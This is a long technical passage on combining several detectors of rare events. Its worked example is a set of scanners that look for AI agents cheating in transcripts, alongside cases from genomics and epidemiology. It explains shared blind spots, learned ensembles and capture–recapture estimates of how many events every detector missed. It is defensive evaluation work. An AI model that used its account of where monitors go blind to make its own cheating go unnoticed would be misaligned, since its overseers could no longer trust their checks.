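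Li and colleagues also show that the answer depends on what the panel is for. When the goal was to reproduce the spread of human answers instead of only the most common one, the 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. A measure of how varied their errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5. Choosing judges carefully helped a little. Replacing at most two judges in a panel of the five or seven most accurate models increased this variety by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The search chose and scored panels on the same items, so the gain may be smaller on new items.

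None of these tasks involved rare events, so the figure of about two votes doesn't carry over directly to a search for cheating. When events are rare, a correlation over all units can miss the dependence that matters. In the original worked example, A, B and C are conditionally independent but have only 2.6 effective votes over all 10,000 transcripts, because they all err more often on events. If 20 of the events become invisible, that figure falls only to 2.4, while the figure for the 100 events falls from 3 to 1.6. An evaluator should therefore calculate the correlation separately for events and event-free units. Even in Kohli's data, the effective number of votes ranged from 1.85 to 2.40 depending on the true label.

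### Models that allow for dependence

If detectors share errors, an evaluator can try to model the dependence between those errors. The available methods need different data and make different assumptions about why the errors are shared.

#### Grouping the detectors

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) assumes that detectors fall into groups. Detectors in the same group draw on one unseen source of information, and the sources are conditionally independent.

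To find the groups without labels, they use the covariances from the previous section. Suppose the evaluator adds a fourth independent detector, E, with a recall of 40% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each covariance is proportional to the product of the two detectors' J values, so the A–B covariance times the C–E covariance should equal the A–E covariance times the B–C covariance. In transcript counts, both products are about 880. If B and C share ten extra false alarms, the second product rises to about 1,190. The mismatch suggests that either B and C or A and E share errors, and comparisons with more detectors can show which pair is responsible.

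Jaffe and colleagues add up such mismatches for every pair and cluster the detectors with the largest totals. They tried this on data from a mutation-detection contest with more than 100 classifiers and more than 100,000 possible mutations. The dependence they found without labels resembled the dependence found using the true labels. The method needs at least four detectors, and its theoretical guarantee is meaningful only with more than three groups. It also can't reveal a blind spot that all the groups share.

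#### Modelling each pair

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, doubt that LLM judges form such neat groups. They instead give every pair of judges a *coupling*, a number that describes how strongly the two tend to flag together. If *v*(*j*) is 1 when judge *j* flags a unit and 0 otherwise, the probability of a pattern of verdicts within each true class is proportional to:

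exp[sum of *h*(*j*)*v*(*j*) + sum over pairs of *W*(*j*,*k*)*v*(*j*)*v*(*k*)]

Here *h* sets each judge's own tendency to flag, and *W* is the coupling between judges. If the couplings are the same for events and event-free units, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with different weights. If the couplings differ, whether two judges agree is evidence beyond their individual votes. If two scanners often raise the same false alarms but rarely catch the same events, their agreement should add less to the case for cheating.

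Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted these models without labels to the verdicts of six LLM judges, then checked the results against known answers.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same couplings in both classes | Different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the passage relevant? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is the summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

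These gains seem to conflict with Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme could get a third independent vote out of the nine judges. Kohli found that the standard methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, and that a method using the correlations was unstable. But he did not test models with couplings. The effective number of votes also describes a plain average, so a rule that learns from the pattern of agreement could still do better.

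The improvement may not carry over to rare events. About half the comments were toxic and about half the summaries were wrong, so the models had plenty of examples of both classes. With different couplings for each class, three detectors have 13 unknowns and only 7 free frequencies. It takes five detectors to have as many free frequencies as unknowns, with 31 of each. Even with six, an evaluator would have to estimate 15 couplings from about 100 events that nobody has identified.

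#### Asking one model repeatedly

An evaluator with only one scanner can run it several times on each transcript, but the repeated verdicts are rarely independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer, and collected 52,500 verdicts. On the test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten repeated verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

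The method uses a *beta-binomial* model, in which each item has its own probability of getting a positive verdict. These probabilities vary around one average for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, and a single extra parameter describes how much they vary. Estimating that parameter in nearly all cases requires at least five verdicts per item, and the model giving the verdicts must accept correct answers clearly more often than incorrect ones.

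A model that treated the ten verdicts as independent produced 95% intervals for the false-positive rate that missed the true value in all 42 settings. The beta-binomial intervals contained it in 90% of settings on the balanced test set, but in only 57% on a harder set where 24% of answers were correct. On the balanced set, they were about twelve times as wide as the independent model's, which fairly reflects how little the repeated verdicts add. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the beta-binomial model still badly underestimated the total error rate. If a scanner has almost no chance of noticing a certain kind of cheating, ten runs will usually give ten clean verdicts, as they would on an honest transcript.

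### How many known events does a check require?

Shared false alarms are easy to check for because they are among the transcripts that both detectors flagged. If the detectors are independent, A and B have 50 flagged transcripts in common, and only 2 are false alarms. If they share 50 false alarms, they have 99 flagged transcripts in common, and about 51 are false alarms. Reading 20 of those 99 at random would turn up about ten false alarms, which would be very unlikely if the detectors were independent.

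Shared misses take much more work to check. An evaluator needs roughly 8/ρ² true events to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation ρ between two detectors' misses at the usual 5% significance level. Because the events are rare, finding that many by reading random transcripts means reading far more transcripts than that.

| Correlation between misses | Events needed | Random transcripts to read at 1% prevalence |
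|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 22 | 2,200 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 20,000 |

When 20 events are invisible, the correlation between A's misses and B's misses is about 0.6. A correlation of 0.2 would be hard to detect even if the evaluator read all 10,000 transcripts, because they contain only 100 events.

Testing whether A and B share blind spots requires events from a source other than the two detectors. The pool of events that A or B detected contains none that both missed, so their misses look negatively correlated even when they share a large blind spot. Estimating how many events both missed is a separate problem.

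According to a National Institutes of Health summary, a follow-up medical paper, *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (Albert and Dodd, 2008), shows that checking even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. When events are rare, though, a small percentage of cases may contain almost none of them. A random 5% of the 10,000 transcripts would contain about five cheating transcripts and would have a 36% chance of including none of the 20 invisible ones.

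## Can a learned ensemble do better than a vote?

A vote uses only whether each detector flagged the unit. Evaluators usually know more, such as how confident each detector was and what kind of transcript it was reading. A *learned ensemble* is a model trained to combine all of this into one verdict or probability. Machine-learning researchers call this *stacking* because one model sits on top of the outputs of others. For rare events, stacking usually has five steps.

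1. Take the union of the flags, so that every unit that any detector flagged becomes a candidate.
2. Describe each candidate by a list of numbers, called *features*. These include each detector's verdict, its confidence score, and facts about the context, such as the length of the transcript.
3. Train a classifier on candidates with known labels.
4. *Calibrate* the classifier, which means adjusting its outputs until they match real frequencies. Of the units that get a probability of 30%, about 30% should contain the event.
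5. Choose a threshold and accept every candidate above it.

*An ensemble approach to accurately detect somatic mutations using SomaticSeq* (Fang, Afshar and colleagues, 2015) describes a learned ensemble for detecting tumour mutations. SomaticSeq merges the single-letter changes that five callers report and describes each one by up to 72 features, some from the callers and some from the sequenced DNA. A series of decision trees together gives each candidate a probability of being a real mutation, and the tool accepts candidates at 0.7 or above. The exact threshold mattered little on the test data because the candidates' probabilities clustered at high and low values.

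### From verdicts to probabilities

Suppose the only features are the verdicts of detectors A and B. A verdict's *likelihood ratio* is its probability on a transcript with an event divided by its probability on a transcript without one. A flag has a ratio of 0.80/0.02, or 40, for A and 0.60/0.01, or 60, for B. When a detector doesn't flag a transcript, the ratio is 0.20/0.98, or about 0.20, for A and 0.40/0.99, or about 0.40, for B.

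Before any detector runs, the odds that a transcript contains cheating are 100 to 9,900, or 1/99. Under conditional independence, multiplying these odds by both ratios gives the odds for each pattern.

| Flagged by | Calculation | Odds | Probability of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/99 × 40 × 60 | 24.2 | 96% |
| Only A | 1/99 × 40 × 0.40 | 0.163 | 14% |
| Only B | 1/99 × 0.20 × 60 | 0.124 | 11% |
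| Neither | 1/99 × 0.20 × 0.40 | 0.0008 | 0.08% |

If missing an event is *r* times as bad as raising a false alarm, the evaluator should accept every transcript whose event probability is above 1/(1 + *r*). When *r* is 7, the threshold is 12.5%, so the evaluator accepts everything A flagged and ignores flags from B alone. At a threshold of 50%, both detectors must flag a transcript, and at 10% a flag from either is enough. The evaluator could have written each of these rules by hand. With verdicts as the only features, a learned model can help choose among such rules, but it can't separate two transcripts that have the same pattern of flags.

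Calibrated probabilities also give an estimate of precision, because the expected precision of a list is the average probability of the units on it. For A's 278 flags, this average is (50 × 96% + 228 × 14%) / 278, or 29%, which matches A's true precision.

These probabilities are correct only at the prevalence for which the evaluator calibrated them. Developers often train on a set that is half positives so that the classifier sees enough events. The prior odds are then 1 instead of 1/99, and a lone flag from A gets a probability of 94%, while one from B gets 92%. An evaluator who trusted those figures would accept all 387 flagged transcripts and expect few false alarms, but 295 of them are false alarms. Dividing the odds by 99 corrects this, as long as the likelihood ratios are the same in the training set and the transcripts being evaluated.

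### What context adds

A learned model becomes more useful when a detector's errors depend on something in the model's input. Suppose A often flags permitted web searches as cheating. The 228 transcripts that only A flagged might then divide as follows.

| Flagged only by A | True events | False alarms | Probability of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searched the web | 8 | 176 | 4% |
| Agent did not search the web | 24 | 20 | 55% |

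A model with information about the searches can accept the second row and reject the first. Its list, including the transcripts that both detectors flagged, has 72 events and 22 false alarms, which gives a recall of 72%, a precision of 77% and an F1 of 0.74. Requiring both flags gives an F1 of 0.64, and accepting either flag gives 0.38.

Detectors' own confidence scores can help in the same way. *SomaticCombiner* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2020) ranked 100 features by how well they separated real mutations from false calls. About half of the top 20 were scores that the callers produce. Most of the others described the DNA fragments carrying the mutation, such as their number and how reliably the sequencer had read them.

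Evaluators can also use context without training anything. Callers often miss mutations that appear in only a few of the DNA fragments, so a majority vote tends to reject them. Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that accepts any mutation reported by at least half the callers. It also accepts a mutation found in under 3% of fragments if the caller MuTect2 reports it, and one found in 3% to 10% if both MuTect2 and Strelka report it. This rule beat a majority vote on samples made to imitate tumours with little cancerous DNA. On whole-genome data, which contained few low-frequency mutations, the rule let in more false calls, so it beat the vote on only two of eight datasets.

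### The ceiling set by the union

Like any second stage, a classifier that filters the union of the flags cannot have higher recall than the union itself, so its recall with A and B is at most 92%. More training data could improve the classifier's precision but would not raise this limit. Adding detector C to the union would raise it to 96%.

Xu (2018), in *A review of somatic single nucleotide variant calling algorithms*, describes SomaticSeq as this kind of filter, one that removes false positives from the union. Fang and colleagues use the genome of a leukaemia patient, for whom other researchers had published 961 mutations, to show the effect of the ceiling.

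| Method | Mutations reported | Published mutations found |
|---|---|---|
| Any of five callers | 55,196 | 93.5% |
| At least three | 5,836 | 90.4% |
| At least four | 2,637 | 88.6% |
| All five | 1,749 | 84.2% |
| SomaticSeq | 2,320 | 89.2% |

Together, the five callers missed 6.5% of the published mutations, so SomaticSeq could not have found those either. It filtered the union's reports well, discarding 96% of them while losing only about four percentage points of recall, but a vote of four out of five did almost as well. SomaticSeq found about six more of the published mutations than the vote did and made 317 fewer reports in total. On a melanoma cell line, both methods found 99.6% of the published mutations, and SomaticSeq's list was 2% shorter. The published lists are incomplete, so nobody can say how many of the additional reports were wrong.

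### Training on known answers

SomaticSeq's best-known results look much better than this. They come from a public contest whose organisers planted artificial mutations in a healthy person's genome, so the true labels are certain. In the hardest version, where the tumour and healthy samples contaminated each other, SomaticSeq had an F1 of 90.5%, compared with 62.4% for MuTect, the best single caller.

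That comparison favours the learned model. Fang and colleagues trained it on a random half of the data and tested it on the other half, so the training and test data came from the same simulated tumour. They also compared it here with single callers rather than a vote, and the leukaemia results suggest that a well-chosen vote can close much of the gap.

Another problem with labels from real data is that they favor a detector that supplied the candidates. Fang and colleagues warn that laboratories usually search for mutations with a popular caller and then validate what it finds. With the same settings, that caller would find 100% of the mutations on the resulting list. They therefore did not consider the published lists a fair way to compare SomaticSeq with individual callers.

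Such labels also damage training. Suppose people check only A's flags in the worked example and treat every other transcript as clean. The 12 events that only B flagged then count as negatives, and a model trained on these labels learns that a flag from B alone is always wrong. Its recall can't exceed 80%, even though it has B's flags as input. Measured against the same labels, its recall can appear to be 100%.

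### Training on agreement

An evaluator without checked labels can use the detectors' agreement instead. *VariantMetaCaller* (Gézsi, Bolgár and colleagues, 2015) did this for inherited variants. It treated a variant as real if all four callers reported it and as false if only one did. It then trained classifiers on the details each caller gives about its reports, such as the quality of the DNA evidence, and used them to score every candidate.

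Gézsi and colleagues checked these labels on simulated genomes. Over 99.8% of the single-letter variants and over 97.6% of the indels that all four callers reported were real. The "false" labels were much less reliable. When the sequencing covered each position more than 30 times, up to half of the single-letter variants and up to 15% of the indels that only one caller reported were real. At very low coverage, an even larger share of these single-letter variants was real.

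The wrong labels did surprisingly little harm. When Gézsi and colleagues removed them all and retrained the model, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision at all levels of recall, rose by less than 0.007% for single-letter variants and less than 0.4% for indels. This is probably because the mislabelled variants resembled the correctly labelled real ones, so mislabelling them would lower the scores of all real variants without changing the ranking much. The model's probabilities were somewhat biased, however, and underestimated its precision on the simulated data. Gézsi and colleagues corrected this with curves fitted to the simulation, where they knew which variants were real.

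In the worked example, all three detectors flagged 24 transcripts, and another 412 were flagged by only one detector. Almost all of the 24 are cheating, but so are 26 of the 412 "negatives". Training would be difficult with so few positives. Gézsi and colleagues had far more in the real exome (the protein-coding part of the genome) they analysed, where the four callers agreed on over 43,000 single-letter variants.

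The larger danger is circularity. If the features include the verdicts, the model can reproduce its labels perfectly by counting votes. Without the verdicts, it learns what unanimously flagged transcripts look like. If these are mostly blatant cases, it may give low scores to subtle cheating that only one detector caught. If all three detectors share 50 false alarms, as in an earlier variation of the example, 68% of the positive labels are wrong, and the model learns to give high scores to transcripts that resemble the false alarms.

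Circularity can affect the test as well. VariantMetaCaller beat every individual caller on the simulated genomes, where the true answers didn't depend on any caller. But for the real exome, the reference list came partly from agreement among several programs, including two of the ensemble's four callers. The list also used inheritance patterns in a family of 17, which are separate evidence, but it still favours variants that callers tend to agree on.

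Wang and colleagues tried almost the same labelling scheme on tumour data and found it no better than a majority vote. Gézsi and colleagues had compared their model with individual callers and other statistical methods, but not with a tuned vote, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

### Training on inferred labels

Another way to do without checked labels is to fit a latent class model, as the Dawid–Skene algorithm does, and use its probabilities. *BAYSIC* (Cantarel, Weaver and colleagues, 2014) did this with four callers and a public database of known variants as a fifth source of votes. It estimates every source's error rates separately for each dataset, then calculates a probability for each pattern of votes, as in the likelihood-ratio table above. By default, it accepts patterns with a probability above 0.8.

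On ten people's genomes, nearly every pattern in which at least two sources agreed passed that threshold. The only pair that failed was one caller together with the database. The learned rule was therefore nearly the same as accepting anything with at least two votes out of five, as one would expect when the sources' verdicts are the only features.

Cantarel and colleagues measured recall against variants that a different laboratory method, a genotyping chip, had confirmed. Outside the protein-coding regions, the union of the four callers found 903,998 of these variants and BAYSIC found 903,984, so BAYSIC's filtering lost only 14. But recall was 83.7% for both, because none of the callers had found the rest.

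The BAYSIC evaluation had no list of false variants, so it used a known property of real ones to judge false alarms. Single-letter changes that swap two chemically similar letters are called transitions, and the rest are transversions. Real variants have two or three transitions for every transversion, while false ones have about half as many transitions as transversions. A list with a higher ratio of transitions to transversions therefore probably contains fewer errors. Raising BAYSIC's threshold raised this ratio and slightly lowered recall.

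*Data programming*, the approach behind the software Snorkel, adds a second model. The user writes simple rules that each vote on a unit or abstain, and a statistical model turns their votes into probable labels. A classifier then learns to predict those labels from the unit itself, for example from the text of a transcript. Once trained, it doesn't need the votes, so it can score units that no rule flagged, and the union no longer limits its recall.

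When events are rare, this could add many false alarms for each event found. Suppose such a classifier examines the 9,613 transcripts that neither A nor B flagged, catches half of the 8 hidden events and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It adds 4 events and 48 false alarms. Catching even half may be optimistic, since all its training labels come from detectors that missed these events. It can find hidden events only if they resemble detected ones in ways the detectors didn't use.

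### Should weak detectors be left out?

A learned ensemble can also decide which detectors to use. *Less is More* (Rayana and Akoglu, 2015) describes SELECT, a system that does this without labels to detect unusual moments in a changing network. One test used emails from the energy company Enron, where the events were days when something important happened, such as a change of chief executive.

SELECT has two ways to choose detectors. The "vertical" method averages all the detectors' scores and treats the average as the truth. It starts with the detector that best matches this average and adds others only if they bring the combined score closer to it. The "horizontal" method takes a majority vote on which days are unusual and drops detectors that too often rank those days low.

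Rayana and Akoglu first combined ten sets of scores, then added ten more that were mostly less informative. They measured success by average precision.

| Method | Ten sets of scores | Twenty sets of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Combine everything | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Favour detectors that differ | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Vertical selection | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Horizontal selection | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The best single detector among the first ten scored 0.73, and only horizontal selection beat it. Horizontal selection also had the highest score in six of the eight settings that Rayana and Akoglu summarise. Some of its advantage could be luck, since its scores were between 0.4 and 2.4 standard deviations above the average for random selections of the same size.

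Selection by agreement assumes that most detectors are roughly right. The specialist detector from an earlier example agrees with neither A nor B, and its 10 flags include all 8 events that both missed. SELECT would probably discard it, although it is the one detector that could increase the ensemble's maximum recall.

When labels are available, the case for dropping weak detectors is less clear. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared keeping every LLM judge or reward model (a model that scores answers) with keeping only the most accurate, using four labelled benchmarks where the task was to choose the better of two answers. Before calibration, keeping fewer judges helped. On one benchmark, the three most accurate of 38 judges together chose the better answer 80.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the whole panel.

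After calibration on half of the labelled pairs, the whole panel had lower log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, than the top three or top five judges on all four benchmarks. On one benchmark, log loss was 0.006 for all 174 judges and 0.013 for the top five. The top ten did about as well as the whole panel, or slightly better, on only one benchmark.

The theory behind this is sound. A judge that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, if the evaluator knows its accuracy and reverses its verdicts. With unlimited labels, extra information can't make the best possible prediction worse. But SELECT has no labels for estimating how far to trust a bad detector, so leaving it out can be safer.

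The size of the reported benefit is harder to believe. The whole panel's log loss on the 38-judge benchmark was 0.016, which means the right answer typically got a probability of about 98%. Yet the same panel was right only 74% of the time before calibration, and adjusting the combined score would not normally add that much information. An improvement this large could happen if nearly all the correct answers had the same label in the data, because calibration would then only need to learn that label.

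None of these benchmarks involved rare events either. On one of them, the whole panel needed 75 labels to reach a low log loss, while the top five needed more than 300. But 75 random transcripts from the worked example would contain less than one event on average. Taking the 75 from the pool of A and B would give about 18 events, although the resulting probabilities would apply only to flagged transcripts.

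### Does a trained model work on new data?

Wang and colleagues tested this on eight whole-genome datasets, four from real tumours and four simulated. They trained four standard types of classifier on each dataset and applied them to the other seven. This gave 28 models to compare with a majority vote of four callers on a childhood brain tumour, where the vote had an F1 of 0.906.

Only three of the 28 models beat the vote. The best scored 0.924 and the worst 0.019, though both were trained on the same melanoma data and differed only in the type of classifier, so a user could not have predicted the low score from the source of the training data. Across the datasets, most of the trained models did worse than individual callers. Training on all the training sets combined did not beat the vote either.

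The vote may have had a small advantage. It required three callers for the brain tumour but only two for one of the simulated tumours, which suggests that Wang and colleagues chose the better threshold after seeing the results. But that advantage can't explain a score of 0.019.

Classifiers did transfer between two of the simulated datasets, whose tumours came from the same simulator and had mutations with similar features. Three of the four classifiers trained on one scored between 0.805 and 0.821 on the other, where the vote scored 0.756. NeuSomatic, a deep-learning ensemble trained on the same simulated data, also did well there but poorly on the remaining datasets. SomaticSeq's results on the leukaemia and melanoma genomes are more encouraging, because its model had learned only from simulated mutations, but it was only slightly better than a vote of four out of five.

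Training on many datasets might help a model adapt to a new one. Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026), in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, tried this with eight detectors that look for wrong labels in tables of data. Their model uses 19 properties of a dataset, such as its size and the balance of its classes, to predict how much weight each detector should get. On average, it performed about as well as Confident Learning, an established method and one of the eight detectors. It did better on some datasets and worse on others.

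### How to test a learned ensemble

Splitting the transcripts at random makes the test too easy, because the ensemble can learn quirks of particular agents or tasks that appear in both halves. The evaluator should hold out whole sources instead. If the transcripts come from five AI models, for example, the ensemble can be trained on four and tested on the fifth, with each model held out in turn. The evaluator should report the worst result as well as the average, since an ensemble that usually works can still fail completely on one source. With 100 events in total, each source has only about 20. Finding 14 of 20 is consistent with a true recall of about 46% to 88%, so small differences on a single source mean little.

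The test labels should also come from somewhere other than the detectors in the ensemble. If A supplied the candidates that people checked, the evaluator can have people check B's and C's flags too, or remove A from the ensemble and test the rest. Planted events can have a similar problem. Ali and colleagues created wrong labels by changing the ones that a simple statistical model found least convincing, and the same type of model was part of their ensemble, so their results may not apply to mistakes that people make.

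The evaluator should compare the learned ensemble with the best single detector and with a vote whose members and threshold were chosen on the same training data. If context matters, the evaluator should also add a simple rule for it to the vote, such as ignoring flags raised only by A when the agent searched the web. In the worked example, the vote with that rule gives exactly the same list as the learned ensemble.

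Checking only the pool inflates the recall estimate for a learned ensemble, just as it does for a single detector. The model that used web searches as context found 78% of the events in the pool but 72% of all events.

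## How many events did every detector miss?

In the worked example, 8 events lie outside the pool of A and B, but in a real search the evaluator wouldn't know how many. *Capture–recapture* is a family of methods for estimating such a number from the overlap between searches. Ecologists developed it to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count the marked fish. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably took about half the fish in the lake.

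Detector A can stand for the first catch and B for the second. After people have adjudicated the pool, A has 80 confirmed events, B has 60, and 48 appear on both lists. A therefore caught 48 of B's 60 events, or 80%. If A is as good at catching B's events as it is at catching events in general, it also caught 80% of all events, so the total is 80/0.80, or 100. In general:

estimated total = (events A found × events B found) / events both found

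This is the *Lincoln–Petersen estimate*. Between them, the two detectors found 92 different events, so they missed about 8. You can get the same figure by multiplying the 32 events only A found by the 12 only B found, then dividing by the 48 both found.

Two detectors are enough here because adjudication removes the false alarms, and with them two of the unknowns. A latent class model needed more than two detectors because it had five unknowns and only three free frequencies. If the searches were repeated, the overlap would still typically vary by chance by about two events either way, which would move the estimate between 96 and 104.

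### Breaking the assumptions

The estimate depends on five assumptions, most of which appear in *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses in children in France*. The first is that the population is closed, meaning both detectors search the same unchanging set of events. The evaluator must also correctly recognise when two reports refer to the same event, and every event on the lists must be real. Finally, the searches must be independent, and a given detector must be equally likely to catch each event. The table shows what happens in the worked example when one of these assumptions fails.

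| What goes wrong | A | B | Both | Estimated total | Estimated misses | Real misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 60 | 48 | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| A quarter of the transcripts change between searches | 80 | 60 | 36 | 133 | 29 | 21 |
| The evaluator fails to match 8 shared events | 80 | 60 | 40 | 120 | 20 | 8 |
| Nobody checks the flags | 278 | 159 | 50 | 884 | 497 | 8 |
| Reviewers confirm 5% of the false alarms | 90 | 65 | 48 | 122 | 15 | 8 |
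| B gets half of the events that only A found | 80 | 76 | 64 | 95 | 3 | 8 |
| A and B share strengths | 80 | 60 | 56 | 86 | 2 | 16 |
| A and B specialise in different events | 80 | 60 | 44 | 109 | 13 | 4 |

The evaluator can easily arrange a closed population by saving a fixed set of transcripts and running both detectors on it. Matching is also easy when the unit is a whole transcript, but not when detectors report passages. In the earlier example with two lists of four suspicious passages, the number of matched pairs rose from 1 to 4 as the tolerance widened. If all the passages were genuine, the estimated total would fall from 16 to 4.

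False alarms distort the estimate most. They lengthen both lists but rarely fall on the same transcript, so the formula overestimates how many events both detectors missed. Applied to the raw flags, it gives 278 × 159 / 50, or about 884 events, when there are only 100. Even careful adjudication leaves some of this error. If reviewers wrongly confirmed one false alarm in twenty, the estimate would rise by 22 events.

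A plausible total can hide the problem. *Capture-recapture methodology to study rare conditions* (Smith, Royer and colleagues, 2017) used insurance claims and other administrative records to estimate how many people in five South Carolina counties had muscular dystrophy and how many had fragile X syndrome, a genetic disorder. It estimated 415 cases of muscular dystrophy, compared with 384 that a nurse had confirmed from medical records, and 140 cases of fragile X syndrome, compared with 141 confirmed the same way.

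But the administrative lists contained only 20% of the confirmed muscular dystrophy cases and 40% of the confirmed fragile X cases, and many people on them did not have the condition. Smith and colleagues had also tightened the case definition until the number of people listed was just below the confirmed total. This left 375 people for muscular dystrophy and 134 for fragile X, to which capture–recapture added only 40 and 6. The estimated totals would therefore have been close to the confirmed totals almost regardless of how well the method worked.

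### Shared strengths and separate specialities

When one search passes findings to another, the overlap between them no longer shows how thorough either search was. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured", like fish set aside from the first net and added to the second. This could happen in an AI evaluation if B is a person who has already seen some of A's findings.

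Detectors that never exchange information can still catch the same events. For each event, let *a* be A's chance of catching it and *b* be B's. With many events, the estimate is close to:

true total × (mean of *a* × mean of *b*) / mean of *ab*

If events that are easy for A also tend to be easy for B, the bottom of the fraction is larger than the top and the estimate is too low. If they tend to be hard for B, the estimate is too high. The detectors don't need equal recall, and some events can be harder than others for one detector, as long as that difficulty isn't correlated with the other detector's chance of catching them.

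Suppose, as before, that half of 100 events are obvious and half are subtle, and that two detectors each catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Each detector finds 60 events and they share 45, so the estimated total is 80. Together they have found 75 different events, so the estimate implies that they missed 5, when they actually missed 25. If reviewers can tell the two kinds apart, separate estimates correctly give 50 obvious and 50 subtle events. But the estimate for subtle events depends on only four or five shared events, and dividing events by difficulty can't help with a kind that neither detector ever finds.

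Planting known events can still lead an evaluator to underestimate the total. If the evaluator plants 50 cheating transcripts and A finds 45, A's recall appears to be 90%, and its 80 natural events suggest a total of 89. If natural events are harder to find than planted ones, A's recall on them is lower and the total is higher. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces planting to software testing in the 1970s and cites the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

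### Chao's lower bound

Anne Chao's estimator uses only the number of events found exactly once, *f*₁, and exactly twice, *f*₂. If the searches found *n* different events in total:

estimated total = *n* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

*A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches to estimating the size of hidden and elusive populations* (2009) explains why this is a lower bound. Suppose an event gets λ detections on average and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent occurrences. Its chances of zero, one and two detections are e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of an average product is at most the product of the two average squares. Applied to events with different values of λ, it gives:

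(share found once)² ≤ share never found × 2 × share found twice

Rearranging this shows that the number of events that every detector missed is at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). It equals this bound when all events are equally easy to find.

The formula suits a scanner that an evaluator runs many times. Suppose the scanner catches each of 40 blatant events half the time and each of 60 subtle ones 5% of the time. After ten runs it has found about 64 events, 19 of them once and 6 of them twice. Chao's formula adds 19²/12, or 30, for an estimate of 94 when the true total is 100. But if the scanner could never catch 20 of the subtle events, the estimate would be about 74. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) states that Chao's estimate is far too low when events differ greatly in how easy they are to find, and proposes bounds that also use the events found three or more times.

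When there are only a few detectors and each is strong, the "lower bound" can be too high. A, B and C together find 96 events, of which 26 are found by one detector and 46 by two, so the formula adds 7 when only 4 are missing. The Poisson model assumes many searches that each have a small chance of success, but A catches 80% of events in one search. A standard correction for *k* searches multiplies the added term by (*k* − 1)/*k*, which reduces the 7 to 5. The remaining error comes from the detectors' different recalls.

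### Three or more detectors

A third detector makes it possible to allow for dependence between pairs. A *log-linear model* writes the logarithm of the expected number of events in each pattern of detections as a sum. The sum has a baseline, one term for each detector, one for each pair that tends to catch the same events, and one for all three together. That last term is the *highest-order interaction*. If it is zero, then:

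missed by all = (found by all three × only A × only B × only C) / (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C)

Suppose A and B share 56 events, as in the table, and C catches half of all events, independently of A and B. All three find 28 events. Another 28 are found by only A and B, 12 by only A and C, and 2 by only B and C. A alone finds 12, B alone 2 and C alone 8. The formula correctly gives 8 missed events, which makes the estimated total 100, compared with 86 from A and B alone.

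This is why *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources. Hospital doctors in France often report cases to the other disease registers too, so the same cases are likely to appear in both sources and a two-source estimate would be too low. Only one of the capture–recapture studies in that review used three sources.

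The extra detector doesn't remove the need for an assumption. Three detectors produce eight patterns, but nobody can count the events that all three missed, so there are seven counts for eight terms. Setting the highest-order interaction to zero assumes that A and B are as strongly associated among the events C caught as among those it missed. Checking this would require the number of events that all three missed, which is what the evaluator is trying to estimate. Every other value of the interaction fits the seven counts equally well and gives a different total. A fourth detector would still require an assumption, because there would be 15 counts for 16 terms.

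When all the detectors share blind spots, the usual assumption can give a total that is much too high. If three detectors each catch 90% of 50 obvious events and 30% of 50 subtle ones, together they find about 83. The formula estimates that they missed 48 events, but they missed only about 17, so its total is 131 instead of 100. An estimate from any two of the detectors would be 80, fewer than the three have already found.

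### Same data, different totals

Jones and colleagues show how much the choice can matter, using lists of people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine. The lists came from records of drug treatment, arrests and probation, and covered 192,551 people. Four log-linear models fitted the overlaps between the lists perfectly.

| Interaction set to zero | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Treatment and arrest | 404,000 |
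| Treatment and probation | 288,000 |
| Arrest and probation | 373,200 |
| All three together | 927,000 |

The last, which is the conventional choice, would mean that 2.7% of people aged 15 to 64 used these drugs, which experts considered infeasible. Adding prison records increased the best-fitting conventional model's estimate to 1,614,000.

They also simulated two populations of 200,000 in which some people were referred from one source to another. The conventional model estimated 173,800 for the first and 306,500 for the second. In the second population, none of the four perfectly fitting models had a 95% interval that contained the true size. A model that described the actual referrals estimated 199,800, but no one could have identified it as the right model from the overlaps alone.

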